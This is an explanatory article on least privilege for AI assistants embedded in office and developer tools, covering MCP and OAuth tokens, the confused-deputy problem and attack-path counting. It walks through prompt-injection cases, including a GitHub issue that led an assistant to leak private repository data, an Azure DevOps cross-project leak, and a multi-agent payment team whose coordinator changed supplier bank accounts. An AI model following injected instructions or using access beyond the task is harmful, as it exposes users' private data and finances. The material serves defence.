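# Least privilege for AI assistants embedded in office and developer software

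## How an embedded assistant gets its permissions

An embedded assistant is an AI agent that works inside another program, such as a mail suite, a code editor or a ticketing system, using the access of that program or its user. It can read messages, open files and change records. Least privilege, a computer security rule from the 1970s, would give the assistant only the permissions its job requires. In practice, an assistant usually works with permissions granted to something else, such as a person's login or a machine account that several programs share. Those permissions tend to cover far more than any single request needs.

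### One request, from the user to the ticket

A support engineer opens ticket 4182, a complaint that a customer emailed, and types "summarize this ticket" into the assistant's side panel. The program that contains the panel, called the host, combines her sentence with its own instructions and a list of available tools, and sends all of this to a language model. The model can only produce text, so it cannot open the ticket itself. It can, however, produce a tool call, which is text that gives the name of a function, such as "get ticket", and its argument, in this case the number 4182. The host reads that output and makes the call.

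To do this, the host needs a connector, a component that lets the assistant call an outside system. Many connectors follow the Model Context Protocol (MCP), which the AI company Anthropic introduced in 2024 and which has become the de facto standard for linking agents to business tools, according to SecurityWeek's *New Enterprise-Ready MCP Specification Brings New Security Challenges*. In Model Context Protocol's *Architecture* (2026), the host runs several clients, each client connects to exactly one server, and the server is the connector. It offers tools, which are functions the model can call, and resources, which are data the model can read. A server can be a process on the engineer's laptop or a remote service reached over the internet.

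If the server is a remote service that requires authorization, the client sends it a request with an access token in the header. Under the July 2026 revision of the protocol, described in Model Context Protocol's *Authorization* (2026), the server must check that the token is valid and was issued specifically for that server. It returns a 401 error if the token is missing or expired, and a 403 if the token lacks the necessary permission. The ticket database also requires a credential, and the server may not forward the client's token to it. Model Context Protocol's *Security Best Practices* forbids this "token passthrough", partly because the database's logs could then attribute the request to the wrong party. The server therefore presents a second credential, which the database checks separately. If both checks succeed, the ticket's text is sent back to the host, the host adds it to the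 model's input, and the model writes the summary.

Both checks establish whether a credential permits an operation, but not whether the engineer wanted it. The server cannot judge that because MCP's designers decided that servers should not read the whole conversation or see into other servers. This is a sensible protection against connectors that collect more than they need, but it also means that a call for ticket 4183 looks the same to the server whether or not the engineer asked for it. Since the July revision, the protocol has also had no sessions, and each request is sent independently (Model Context Protocol, 2026).

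In the Model Context Protocol (MCP), only the host has the full conversation, and the host is responsible for consent. MCP's *Specification* (2025) requires hosts to obtain explicit consent before invoking any tool, but states that the protocol itself "cannot enforce" this principle, so how well consent works depends on whoever built the host. Authorization is also optional in MCP, and no permission check applies when a tool returns the customer's words to the model's context.

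### Principals, tokens and scopes

Access systems grant permissions to principals. *The Protection of Information in Computer Systems* (Saltzer and Schroeder, 1975) defines a principal as the entity that receives authorizations, and therefore as "the unit of accountability in a computer system". A principal can be a person or a program. A program's own account is called a service account; a nightly backup job has one so that it can run with no one present. Logs record which principal took an action, so an assistant that works under an engineer's account leaves entries that look like the engineer's own.

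OAuth is the usual way to give a program part of a person's access. Before it, people gave outside programs their passwords. *The OAuth 2.0 Authorization Framework* (Hardt, 2012) lists the problems this caused: the program had to store the password, it gained all of the person's access, and the person could revoke one program's access only by changing the password, which revoked access for all of them. OAuth replaces the password with an access token, a string that stands for a limited set of permissions over a limited time. In Hardt's example, a woman wants a printing service to print pictures she keeps on a photo-sharing site. She signs in to an authorization server trusted by the site, then approves the request. The server issues a token to the printing service, which never sees her password.

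The named permissions attached to a token are its scopes, and they can make quite fine distinctions. Microsoft's *Understanding delegated access* explains that an app with the scope Chat.ReadBasic can list the chats a user belongs to, but it needs Chat.Read to show the messages.

MCP uses bearer tokens, which the IETF, the internet's main standards body, defines as tokens that any holder can use in any way that any other holder can. A stolen token therefore works as well for a thief as for the client it was issued to. Permissions also tend to accumulate. Under MCP's guidance, a client should start with the scopes listed in the server's first refusal and request more when a call fails for lack of permission. Each new request should include the old scopes, so that the client keeps permissions that other operations need. An assistant that gained a "write" scope on Monday to close a ticket may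 therefore still have it on Tuesday, when somebody wants a summary. OAuth allows a client to obtain a narrower token at renewal, but developers have to build the client to request one.

If the server names no scopes at the outset, the client requests every scope the server advertises. Model Context Protocol justifies this by saying that a general-purpose client does not know which scopes to choose and that the user can decide at the consent screen. The same document warns that users decline dialogs with excessive scopes and that over-broad requests come to seem normal. These warnings cast doubt on relying on the consent screen to fix the problem. With several connectors, the excess access adds up to unioned permissions, the sum of what all of an assistant's tools and credentials allow.

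### Four sources of authority

In the simplest arrangement, the assistant **runs as the user**. A coding assistant in an editor or terminal is typically a process under the developer's login, so the operating system lets it do what the developer can do, including reading files, using the keys in the home directory, and running command-line tools that are already signed in. The operating system shows no consent screen and attaches no scopes to this access. MCP servers on the same machine usually work this way too. They take their credentials from the environment instead of going through OAuth, and unless confined, they run with the same privileges as the client that launched them. MCP's guidance recommends running them in a sandbox with minimal default privileges.

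An assistant can instead **act for the user through a delegated token**. The resource then checks both the app's scope and the user's own rights, and allows the request only if both are sufficient. In Microsoft's example, Alice wants to open a OneDrive file through an app. The request fails if the app lacks the Files.Read scope for Alice, or if it has the scope but the file is in another person's drive. According to Microsoft's *Permissions overview*, even an app with a scope as broad as Files.Read.All can open only the files that the user it acts for can already open.

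Limiting the assistant to the intersection of the app's scope and Alice's rights protects her colleagues from her assistant, but it does little to protect Alice. If a stranger manages to steer the assistant, both permission checks still succeed because the app still has its scope and Alice still has her rights. The stranger then has access to everything inside the intersection.

In the third arrangement, which Microsoft calls application-only access, the assistant **uses the host's service account**, and the system does not check the user's own permissions. Microsoft's *Understanding application-only access* says that an app with a given role has "fully unconstrained access" to whatever the role governs. Its example is a script that emails a team whenever a new report appears in a folder. Once an administrator grants it the Mail.Send permission, the script can send mail as any user in the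 organization, although Exchange also lets administrators limit such a permission to particular mailboxes. Everyone who talks to an assistant that uses such an account shares one identity. The database cannot distinguish a manager from an intern or a member of the public, so the host's own code has to enforce any differences in access. Microsoft advises developers to avoid this arrangement for tasks that people would ordinarily log in to do with their own data.

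Finally, an assistant can **have an account of its own**. The mechanism resembles the previous one, but no other program depends on the account, so an administrator can keep its permissions small and revoke them without breaking anything else. The logs also show which actions the assistant took. In February 2026, the US standards agency NIST released a draft concept paper on this subject, *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* (Booth, Fisher and colleagues, 2026). According to Biometric Update's *NIST concept paper explores identity and authorization controls for AI agents*, the proposed project would examine how to trace an action to the nonhuman identity that performed it and then to the person who delegated the permission. Experts disagree about whether separate accounts reduce what agents can reach or only add more accounts with broad permissions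 to manage.

Real products combine these methods. An assistant in a code editor might run as the developer, hold a delegated token for the service that stores the code, and query a database through a connector with a service credential. Its effective authority is every operation it can cause on any resource, directly or through its tools, so it includes the permissions from all three.

### Least privilege, ambient authority and a compiler

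Saltzer and Schroeder stated the principle of least privilege in 1975: every program and every user should operate with "the least set of privileges necessary to complete the job". Their main reason was that this limits the damage from an accident or error. It also reduces the number of ways privileged programs can interact, which makes improper use less likely. *Star Wars and the Principle of Least Privilege*, on the Shostack + Friends Blog, reprints the passage.

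Least privilege is difficult to apply to an assistant because its job is hard to define. A backup program has one job, so an administrator can write down once what it needs, but the ticket assistant gets a new job with each request a user types. Permissions wide enough for all of those requests are much too wide for any one of them. A task-scoped permission, which covers only the actions and resources of one task and ends with the task, would fit the principle better, but a person or a program has to work out what the task needs before it starts.

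An older obstacle is that most operating systems run on ambient authority. A program names an object and an operation, and the system allows or denies the request based on the program's identity. The program cannot specify which of its permissions it means to use, or on whose behalf. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988), the classic account of the consequences, tells a "nearly true" story from Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers.

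Tymshare kept a compiler in a system directory called SYSX. Customers ran it on their programs and could name a file to receive debugging output. The company's engineers later changed the compiler to also collect statistics on how people used the language, which it stored in a file called STAT in the same directory. To let it write there, they gave it a "home files license", which allowed a program to write to any file in its home directory. That directory also contained the billing records, in a file called BILL. A customer learned the file's name and supplied it as the destination for debugging output. The compiler passed the name to the operating system, which allowed the write because the compiler had the license, and the debugging output overwrote the billing records.

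Hardy considers the obvious fixes and rejects them. The compiler cannot refuse to write to other directories, because customers have good reasons to send output there. It cannot refuse to write output to SYSX, because some people have legitimate access to that directory, and the name did not exist when the programmers wrote the code. Banning only writes to BILL would leave the other sensitive files exposed. The output code was correct when it was written and became wrong when the compiler was given the license. Hardy concludes that the compiler was acting for two parties, with some authority from each and no way to keep the two authorities separate. The term "confused deputy" describes a program that has legitimate authority and is tricked into using it by someone who lacks that authority.

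Tymshare tried a system call that let a program "switch hats" between its two authorities, but some applications soon needed more than two. Hardy prefers the capability, an unforgeable ticket that both identifies an object and authorizes its holder to use it. The customer would give the compiler a ticket for the output file instead of a name, so a customer with no ticket for BILL could not designate it as the output file.

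An MCP server can become a confused deputy in Hardy's sense even when no model misbehaves. Some MCP servers are proxies that connect many clients to an outside service, and some of these use a single fixed identity with that service. When a user first approves the connection, the service may store a cookie that records consent for the proxy. An attacker can then register their own client with the proxy and send the user a link. The service finds the cookie, skips the consent screen, and the resulting authorization code goes to the attacker, whose client the user never approved. Model Context Protocol therefore requires such proxies to record which clients each user has approved and to check that record before contacting the service.

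### What an ordinary service account does not have to face

The Tymshare compiler's code was fixed, so its engineers could have listed every place where it wrote to a file. An assistant's host also has fixed code, but the model chooses the tool calls at run time, based on the text it is given. *SoK*, a survey of agent security (Shi, Du and colleagues, 2025), uses the permission to read email as an example. An agent can use the same permission to summarize meeting notes or to extract password-reset links, depending on the content it is processing.

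Strangers write some of that content. Prompt injection is text in a document, message or web page that an assistant follows as if its user had written it. It works because a language model receives instructions and data in the same stream, with no clear boundary between them. The customer who sent the complaint in ticket 4182 could have included instructions for the assistant. If the model follows them, the assistant is hijacked, meaning that an attacker chooses its next actions. The next tool call still uses the same valid token as the first.

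This also limits what Hardy's remedy, capabilities, can do. The security company Semgrep recommends them for agents in *Security Like It's 1977* (2026), and they would help. But the compiler's code specified which capability to use for statistics and which for the customer's output. In an assistant, the model makes that choice, and the attacker has already reached the model. Capabilities protect an assistant to the extent that the host withholds the ones the task does not need.

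Specialists disagree about how new the problem is. Alongside its concept paper, NIST (2026) asked the public what unique problems agents bring compared to other software. Tabata (2026), in *Authorization in MCP 2026-07-28*, argues that the concerns behind MCP's authorization rules are long familiar from existing identity systems, and that organizations mainly need to apply established practice consistently. Shi and colleagues see a structural mismatch between fixed permissions and an agent whose trustworthiness changes with what it reads. Tabata seems right about tokens, since issuing, checking and renewing them is well-understood work. But that work doesn't address which actions the agent chooses, and on that point Shi and colleagues are more convincing.

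They go too far in concluding that static access control cannot govern agents. Their proof, by reduction from the halting problem, shows that no procedure can determine for an arbitrary agent whether it will ever attempt a forbidden action. The same is true of arbitrary programs, and operating systems have restrained those for decades without predicting their behavior. A database can block deletions without any prediction of who will attempt them. A fixed permission cannot separate good uses of an allowed operation from bad ones, which is a reason to allow fewer operations.

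### Four questions for each incident

The incidents in the following sections involve different products and kinds of access, so it helps to ask the same questions about each. We can try these questions on the ticket first.

For ticket 4182, anyone who knows the support address could put text in front of the assistant. Connector developers could too, because their tool descriptions also enter the model's context, as Christian Schneider's *Why MCP security is different* points out.

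With a delegated token, the assistant can reach every ticket the engineer can read, within the token's scopes, while with the host's service account it may be able to reach every ticket the company has. The resources and operations that a hijacked or mistaken assistant can affect are called its blast radius. Some researchers estimate it with a compromise model, in which they assume the assistant has been hijacked and work out how far the harm would spread.

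An attacker who uses the assistant to read other customers' tickets gains nothing until the contents reach the attacker. In a ticketing system, a reply to the attacker's own ticket can deliver them, because it goes straight to the person who sent the ticket. The attacker can do damage without receiving any data if the assistant has permission to delete.

A token limited to reading ticket 4182 would have blocked both the search through other tickets and the reply. The assistant could still have given the engineer a false summary, which no permission on the ticket database could prevent.

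## The GitHub connector: one token for every repository

GitHub is a website where programmers store and share code. Each project has a repository that holds its files, their history and its issues (bug reports and requests). Someone who wants to change the code opens a pull request, which others can read and discuss. Anyone can read a public repository, and anyone with an account can normally file an issue there. Only people the owner has admitted can see a private repository. Many developers keep both kinds under one account.

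GitHub publishes its own connector, the GitHub MCP server. Users can sign in through OAuth or with a personal access token, a string they create in their account settings and put in the host's configuration. The older "classic" type of token has broad scopes and can't be limited to particular repositories. GitHub's *Managing your personal access tokens* warns that it gives access to every repository in the user's personal account and every organization repository the user can access. A fine-grained token, which GitHub introduced in 2022, covers only the repositories the user selects.

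### What the "repo" scope covers

Parkinson, Wang and Mustafa (2026), in *Towards Elastic Least Privilege for Agent Planning*, count effective authority in pairs of an operation and a resource. Reading issues in one repository is one pair, and opening a pull request there is another. For a token with a set of scopes F, the footprint A(F) is the union of the operations that each scope allows:

A(F) = A(s₁) ∪ A(s₂) ∪ … ∪ A(sₙ)

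Here s₁ to sₙ are the scopes in F. In a union, an operation that two scopes both allow counts only once. The connector's README (GitHub, 2026) lists the scopes each tool needs. The tool that reads code scanning alerts (warnings about possible security flaws) accepts either "security_events" or "repo", so adding "security_events" to a token that already has "repo" gives the assistant no new alerts. Adding "read:org" does extend its access, because it lets the assistant list the members of a team.

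Adding a scope can enlarge the footprint but never shrink it, so the footprint of an MCP client that keeps its old scopes tends to grow as it works. An assistant with several connectors holds several credentials, and its combined permissions are the union of their footprints, limited by the rights of the accounts behind them.

A single scope on a classic GitHub token can grant more access than a task needs. The README lists "repo" as the required scope both for reading the log of an automated build and for starting a build, so a token that can be used to read the log can also be used to start a build, if the user has the right to do so. The security advice in the README is to grant only the necessary permissions, but "repo" is the first scope listed under "Minimum scopes".

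According to Parkinson and colleagues, a classic token with this scope gives an assistant about 40 tools, including 16 that can write, and they work in any repository open to the user. Their worked example has a user with 50 repositories: 48 private ones, a public project the user maintains, and another the user contributes to. The assistant therefore has 40 × 50 = 2,000 pairs of tool and repository, of which 16 × 50 = 800 can write. Summarizing the open issues of one repository requires only two of these pairs, both read-only.

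The figure of 2,000 pairs is approximate. Some tools, such as the one that returns the user's own profile, take no repository, and a contributor usually has fewer rights in someone else's project than in their own. But even if half of the pairs were excluded, 998 of the remaining 1,000 would be surplus.

### The Invariant Labs demonstration

In May 2025 Marco Milanta and Luca Beurer-Kellner of Invariant Labs, a security company in Zurich, showed how a stranger could use that surplus access. Invariant Labs' *GitHub MCP Exploited* (2025) describes an account with a public repository for a simple Pacman game and several private repositories that held personal projects and sensitive information about the owner. The researchers used GitHub's connector to link the account to Claude Desktop, Anthropic's chat program, running Claude 4 Opus, then a very recent model. Playing the attacker, they posted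 instructions for the assistant in an issue on the Pacman repository.

The owner only asked the assistant to look at the open issues. While reading them, the assistant came across the attacker's instructions and followed them. It read information from the private repositories, then opened a public pull request on the Pacman repository that contained it. The leaked information included the names of private projects, the owner's plan to move to South America and the owner's salary.

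The researchers staged the attack on demonstration repositories, so there was no real victim. *MCP-38* (Shen, Toyoda and Leung, 2026), a catalog of threats to MCP systems, describes attackers planting malicious files, but Invariant Labs' own report describes a GitHub issue and a test account. The demonstration shows that the permissions were sufficient for the leak and that the safety training of a leading model in 2025 did not reliably prevent it, though one successful run does not give a success rate.

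Anyone with a GitHub account could have written text that this assistant would read, and at least one person has since tried a similar attack outside a laboratory. Microsoft (2026) found someone testing hidden instructions in issues on a fork (a copy) of a major open-source documentation project. An AI bot there handled each new issue automatically, so the attacker did not need to wait for a user to ask for a summary. The bot could search the repository, read its files and create pull requests. Microsoft believes the person was finding out which attacks worked before disclosing or exploiting them.

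The assistant in the demonstration could reach the private repositories because the connector works on the user's account, according to heise online's *Attack via GitHub MCP server*. The data got out through a pull request, an ordinary GitHub function. Invariant Labs therefore says that the connector's code has no flaw and that GitHub cannot fix the problem with a patch to the server.

As another safeguard, Claude Desktop asks users by default to confirm each tool call. According to DevClass' *Researchers warn of prompt injection vulnerability in GitHub MCP*, developers can avoid the leak by checking each action carefully, but the researchers suspect that many users choose "always allow". Parkinson and colleagues cite an AI vendor's report that users of its coding agent approved 93% of permission prompts. Most of those requests were presumably harmless, so the figure does not measure mistakes,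 but someone who has approved dozens of harmless calls in a row may easily miss a harmful one.

The assistant needed no special access to summarize the issues, because they were public. If its token had covered only the Pacman repository, it would have had no private information to publish.

### Two acceptable permissions and a leak

GitHub had no reason to refuse any single call in the demonstration. The owner was entitled to read the private repositories and open pull requests on the public one, and people ask assistants to do both every day.

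The problem is not visible in the footprint A(F), because a union contains only what is in its parts. The danger comes from performing permitted actions in sequence. Once the assistant has read a private file, the text stays in the model's context, and the model can copy it into any later call. Text can therefore leak from any private repository the assistant can read to any public one it can write to. The user with 50 repositories has 48 × 2 = 96 of these routes.

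Suppose this user split the work between two assistants that shared no context. One could use all 40 tools on the 48 private repositories (1,920 tool-repository pairs), and the other could use them on the two public ones (80 pairs). Together they would hold the same 2,000 permissions as before, but neither could move data from a private repository to a public one.

The programmer Simon Willison, in *GitHub MCP Exploited*, calls the dangerous combination the "lethal trifecta": access to private data, exposure to malicious instructions, and a way to send information out. Parkinson and colleagues observe that this is "a property of what is held together, not of any single call". Access systems usually check one call at a time, so those checks will miss the combination.

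A user can reduce the footprint by removing tools, by removing repositories, or both. The connector has a read-only mode, which GitHub's *Server Configuration Guide* lists alongside its other settings, and since December 2025 users have also been able to enable tools one by one, such as those for reading issues and fetching files, as GitHub (2025) announced. For the same 50 repositories, the choices compare roughly like this:

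| Arrangement | Tools | Repositories | Pairs | Pairs that can write | Private-to-public routes |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Classic token, all 40 tools | 40 | 50 | 2,000 | 800 | 96 |
| Classic token, read-only mode | 24 | 50 | 1,200 | 0 | 0 |
| Classic token, two reading tools | 2 | 50 | 100 | 0 | 0 |
| Token for one public repository, all 40 tools | 40 | 1 | 40 | 16 | 0 |
| Token for one public repository, two reading tools | 2 | 1 | 2 | 0 | 0 |

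All four reductions block the route that Invariant Labs used, but some protect more than others. In read-only mode, the assistant can still read all 48 private repositories into its context. If it also has an email or web connector, an attacker can send the data out that way, because the assistant's permissions are the union of those granted to all its tools. With a token for one public repository, the attacker could still deface the project's issues or propose bad code, but could not steal from private repositories, whatever other connectors were present.

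Read-only mode and tool lists also restrict the connector but don't change the token's permissions. The README suggests keeping the token in an environment variable or a local file. An assistant that can run commands on the same computer may be able to find the token there and use it without going through the connector. Parkinson and colleagues list such leftover credentials among the reasons an agent's real authority can exceed what anyone has recorded.

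GitHub has added other protections since the demonstration. In August 2025 it began scanning the connector's tool calls on public repositories for secrets, which GitHub (2025) described as a defense against prompt injection. Secret scanning looks for credentials such as passwords and access keys, so it could stop an assistant from publishing a token, but it would not have flagged a salary or a plan to move abroad. Since January 2026 the connector has also hidden tools that require a scope the user's classic token lacks, according to GitHub (2026). This hides few tools from a user whose token has the "repo" scope, because that scope covers so many of them.

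By default, GitHub's tools for agentic workflows, which run AI agents on a repository automatically, can read only the current repository and public ones. GitHub requires additional authentication for any other private repository. An agent running on a public project with this default therefore has no private code to leak. As Invariant Labs says, GitHub could not have prevented the attack by patching the connector's code, but its defaults still affect how many users are exposed.

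### The same attack across projects in Azure DevOps

Azure DevOps, Microsoft's service for managing software development, groups code, build pipelines, wikis and work items into projects. A company can give different people access to different projects. In July 2026, researchers from Manifold Security disclosed an attack through Microsoft's official connector for the service. Underhill (2026) reports in *Azure DevOps Prompt Injection Targets AI Coding Agents* that the assistant works with the signed-in user's permissions in every project they can access.

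The attacker needed access to only one project, where they opened a pull request with instructions in its description. The web page did not display these instructions, but the connector passed them to the assistant. When a developer asked the assistant to review the pull request, it accessed a pipeline in a second project that the attacker could not access, retrieved confidential content from that project's wiki, and posted it on the attacker's pull request. The reviewer's access across projects made this possible, as the "repo" scope had on GitHub. Because the assistant used the reviewer's legitimate permissions, the activity looked authorized.

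Fewer people could have planted the text than on a public GitHub repository, because the attacker needed access to a project, as a contractor might have, or control of a colleague's account. But the data could leak to any place the attacker could read, public or private, including their own pull request. The 96 routes in the GitHub example are therefore an undercount wherever an attacker has partial access, because a private repository they can read works as well as a public one.

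Limiting the assistant to the project that contains the pull request would have stopped the leak and left most reviews unaffected, though a reviewer would have to grant more access when a change depended on code in another project. Removing the assistant's write access would defeat its purpose, since posting comments is a large part of what a reviewing assistant is for.

Microsoft acknowledged and triaged the researchers' report, according to Underhill. It had already built a defense called spotlighting, which marks untrusted content to help a model distinguish data from instructions. The connector's tools for pipelines and wikis used it, but the tool that returned pull request descriptions did not. Microsoft could add spotlighting to that tool, but the researchers note that it makes prompt injection harder without ruling it out. Spotlighting also doesn't change the reviewer's permissions,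 so an injection that gets past it can reach every project that this one could.

### A token for one repository, and the next task

GitHub's fine-grained tokens could have prevented the attack that Invariant Labs demonstrated in 2025, and they had been available for almost three years. The user chooses which repositories the token covers and sets each permission to no access, read, or read and write. GitHub (2022) gave the example of a token that can read issues and do nothing else, "not even read the contents of a repository". If the owner of the Pacman game had used a token like this, limited to that repository, the assistant could still have followed the attacker's instructions, but GitHub would have refused its requests for the private repositories and its attempt to open a pull request. With a fine-grained token, the connector still shows the model every tool, but GitHub's servers reject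 any call the token does not permit, so the protection does not depend on the model's judgment.

Some users cannot get such a token for their work. Outside collaborators, who work on an organization's repositories without being members of it, can access those repositories only with a classic token, and a few GitHub functions also require one.

The larger problem comes with the user's next request. In an example from Parkinson and colleagues, the user first asks the assistant to summarize issues and then to fix a failing build, which requires permission to write code. A third task may involve another repository. A single token for all three tasks must include every permission that any of them needs, so the assistant has write access while it reads strangers' issues, even though the summary doesn't require it. If that other repository is private, the token also opens a private-to-public route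 where there was none before, and one route is enough for an attack.

The README recommends separate tokens for separate projects, which works if the user also keeps the assistants separate. But a user who tires of swapping tokens might install the connector twice in the same host, once with a token for the public project and once with a token for the private one. Each token would cover only one project, but the assistant could use both, so it could again move data between the two repositories.

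Invariant Labs considers token permissions too rigid and recommends a rule that the host's security software enforces while the assistant works. Its example rule limits each session to one repository. After a call names a repository, the software blocks any call that names a different one. This would have stopped the leak even with a classic token, without requiring the user to predict which repository the next session would need. It would also block legitimate work that spans two repositories, such as moving private code into a public project. The rule controls only calls that pass through the software, which Invariant Labs sells, and that commercial interest may bias its view of tokens. *MCP Vulnerability Catalog*, by sammorrowdrums, recommends both measures, along with avoiding "Always Allow" for untrusted content, but still rates the attack as only partly preventable.

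People tend to leave unneeded permissions in place. Parkinson and colleagues cite a finding that 99.8% of 447,000 GitHub workflows, the automated jobs that build and test code, had more permissions than they needed. A workflow does much the same job every time it runs, so its permissions should be easier to trim than those of an assistant whose tasks change with each request.

A GitHub App, a program registered with GitHub under its own identity, can already obtain tokens that expire after an hour and work only on named repositories with named permissions. There is not yet a reliable way to choose those repositories and permissions before each task. Some researchers are building systems that derive them from the user's request, while Parkinson and colleagues would let the assistant start with very little access and get more for minutes at a time.

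## Experiments that assume the assistant is already hijacked

The Invariant Labs demonstration worked because Claude 4 Opus followed instructions in an issue filed by a stranger. A more resistant model might have ignored them, and the owner's token would then have looked harmless even though it gave access to the same private repositories. A compromise model assumes the assistant is already hijacked, so its estimate of the risk doesn't depend on the language model's judgment. In *Bounded Agents*, Muruaga (2026) argues that builders of agent systems should expect some component to fail and limit the damage in advance.

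### Counting the paths between four tools

The analysis assumes that the attacker controls every decision the model would normally make. It therefore disregards instructions such as "always ask before deleting", because they are only text in the model's input and the attacker's text can override them. It treats a confirmation step in the host's own code as a safeguard, since the model cannot skip it.

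Next, the analyst lists every credential and tool the assistant can use, including easily overlooked tools. In *AIAUTHZ*, Kodathala (2026) put a gateway between assistants and their tools to check each call. When the assistants' built-in shell, file and web tools were left on, the model used those instead and never contacted the gateway.

The analyst then marks entry points, where outsiders can write text that the assistant will read; sensitive sources, which hold data outsiders should not see; and exits, where the assistant can put data that outsiders can read. A path connects an entry point, a sensitive source, and an exit. Entry points still matter when the analyst assumes a hijacking, because they show who could carry it out and because an assistant that never reads outsiders' text is much harder to take over.

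Suppose a small software company gives one assistant access to mail, tickets, files and code. Outsiders can write to mail and tickets. Mail, files and code hold confidential material, while the tickets do not (at many companies they would). Data can leave through mail, through replies to tickets, and through code, because the company publishes some of its repositories. The number of paths is:

2 entry points × 3 sensitive sources × 3 exits = 18

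On one of these paths, a customer's ticket makes the assistant copy a salary spreadsheet from the files into its reply.

Now suppose the company uses four assistants with one tool each, and they share no context. Only the mail assistant has an entry point, a sensitive source and an exit. Its only path runs from an incoming email, through the other messages in the mailbox, to a new outgoing email. The ticket assistant reads strangers' text but can't access anything confidential, and the other two never read strangers' text.

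The company can try other arrangements and count again each time:

| Arrangement | Calculation | Paths |
|---|---|---|
| One assistant with all four tools | 2 × 3 × 3 | 18 |
| The same assistant, unable to send mail or publish code | 2 × 3 × 1 | 6 |
| The same assistant without the mail tool | 1 × 2 × 2 | 4 |
| Two assistants, one for mail and tickets, one for files and code | (2 × 1 × 2) + (0 × 2 × 1) | 4 |
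| Four assistants with one tool each | 1 + 0 + 0 + 0 | 1 |

Splitting the work between two assistants leaves fewer paths than closing two exits, and the company keeps every tool. However, neither assistant can answer a ticket with text from a file.

These numbers are only a guide. A path to the salary spreadsheet counts the same as a path to the lunch menu, and the numbers cover theft but not destruction, which doesn't require a way to send data out. If the single assistant can delete items in all four places, outsiders have 2 × 4 = 8 ways to make it destroy something, and stopping it from sending mail removes none of them.

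The count also leaves out how long an attack lasts and how fast it happens. An attacker who makes the assistant create a mail-forwarding rule keeps receiving messages after the session ends. An assistant can copy files faster than anyone can read an alert, so a cap on its calls may matter as much as a narrower scope. Muruaga's design gives each session a budget it cannot exceed, such as two transfers. It also blocks every action while its log is unreachable, so an attacker cannot avoid being recorded by disabling the log. Recovery needs separate measures because even a complete log of deletions does not restore the files.

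### An accounts team whose members each looked safe

The figure of one path for four assistants holds only if they never pass text to each other. In *Taming AI Agents with seL4*, Alhindi (2026) built a team of five agents that pass text to each other to pay a firm's suppliers. One agent reads the suppliers' email, another checks invoices against orders, a third approves payments and a fourth makes them. A coordinator divides up the work and maintains the bank's list of payees.

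The team of agents runs on seL4, a small operating-system kernel with machine-checked proofs that its code enforces the separation between programs. seL4 uses capabilities, the unforgeable tickets that Hardy preferred to names. Each agent runs in its own compartment and can call a function only if it holds the capability for that function. The email agent can only read the inbox, so an email that tells it to pay someone cannot by itself cause a payment.

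Alhindi's setup fixes all the capabilities before the system starts, so a program can trace how text moves through the whole team. The program draws an arrow from one agent to another wherever the first can pass text to the second, directly or through a shared tool such as the ledger. It then flags any agent that can change something or send data out if both outsiders' text and private data can reach it. None of the five agents had all three properties on its own, but four of them did within the team. Text from an email could pass through the invoice agent to the coordinator, and through notes in the ledger to the agents that approve and make payments.

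To test the prediction, Alhindi sent the team an email from a supplier's usual address, as if an attacker had taken over the supplier's mailbox. The email contained a genuine invoice, details of a new bank account and a note for any AI assistant that read it. In 23 of 40 runs the note reached the coordinator, and in seven the coordinator changed the supplier's account in the bank. In one of those seven runs, it also replaced the accounts of two other suppliers.

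No money went to the attacker in any run, because the approvals still had the old account numbers. But the altered payee list remained, and the next payment would use it. A clerk who checked only that day's payments would have found nothing wrong.

Alhindi then replaced the email agent with a small parser with no language model. It extracts the invoice number, order number, total and supplier, and discards the rest. In another 40 runs, the note reached no agent and no account changed. This works for invoices because the team needs only those four fields from each email. An assistant that summarizes complaints has to read them, so its owner would have to remove its access to private data or its ability to act instead.

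The design also helps after a hijacking. The ledger gets the calling agent's identity from the kernel, so a hijacked agent cannot sign an entry with another agent's name. A supervisor program can also stop one agent while the others continue. Neither measure would restore the payee list. Alhindi tried only one team and one malicious email, so the seven changes in 40 runs are evidence that the attack path works, but they don't measure how often such attacks succeed.

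### A bad request and a harmful result

Tests of prompt injection often report a single success rate, which combines what the model requested with what the system allowed. *Compromise Is Not Consequence* (Hagverdiyev, 2026) measures them separately. For example, a user might ask for a summary of report.txt, and text in the file causes the model to request that the file be deleted. The attacker has steered the model, but the file is deleted only if a service carries out the request.

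In Hagverdiyev's notation, a request q names an action, a resource and any arguments. I_t is the set of requests that task t permits, and p is the policy that the service applies. The two events are:

C(q, t) = 1 if q is outside I_t, and 0 otherwise

H(q, p, t) = 1 if C(q, t) = 1 and the service executes q under p, and 0 otherwise

C records model compromise and H records harmful execution. A narrower token can change H from 1 to 0 while C stays at 1.

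A language model's output varies from run to run, which can make a comparison of tokens unfair. If the model happens to request a deletion in the broad-token run and a harmless read in the narrow-token run, the narrow token looks better only because the requests differed. Hagverdiyev therefore recorded each request once and replayed it under four kinds of authorization, resetting the files, mailboxes, calendars and accounts between replays. The first was a broad token, which was valid but had no limits on actions or resources. The second was a token that listed the permitted actions and resources. The third kept that list and added proof that the sender held a private key. The fourth kept the list and instead added a decision by a separate policy program.

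The main experiment ran five small open models, with 3 to 8 billion parameters, on local hardware. Each model faced each of 128 invented scenarios ten times. The models made 6,374 valid decisions after reading the attacker's text, and 2,054 of these were requests outside the task. Under the broad token, 1,649 of those requests did harm. The rate varied from 8.9% of valid decisions for Qwen3 4B to 37.8% for Llama 3.1 8B. Under each of the three scoped arrangements, none of the requests did harm.

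The remaining 405 requests failed even with the broad token. In one, the model asked for a calendar that did not exist. Counting these 405 among the requests the narrow tokens stopped would overstate the benefit of narrow tokens.

Hagverdiyev says that zero is the expected result, since a service that correctly refuses everything not on a list will refuse these requests too. The individual cases are more informative. In one, the user wanted a summary of an inventory file, and the injected text led the model to request the payroll file. Both requests were reads, so a general "read files" scope would have allowed the leak. The token prevented it because it named only the inventory file. The private key and the separate policy program made no difference to the results, but the key protects against stolen tokens, which these scenarios didn't test.

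No permitted request was refused, but Hagverdiyev did not score the final answers, so we don't know whether users got their work done. After each refusal, the model had one more turn, which Hagverdiyev counted as safe if the model made a successful permitted request or did nothing. By this generous measure, Mistral 7B continued safely after 54% of refusals under the basic scoped token, and Qwen3 did so after all of them.

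The experiment also started with correct permissions, which Hagverdiyev listed by hand for each task. A working product would have to automate that step. Even a correct list does not prevent every misuse. In an earlier pilot, an assistant paid a legitimate bill twice. The token permitted the payment and contained no record that the assistant had already made it.

An assistant can also do harm without an attacker. Llama 3.2 3B twice made a harmful call under the broad token when its input contained no injected text.

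### Forced attacks in AgentDojo

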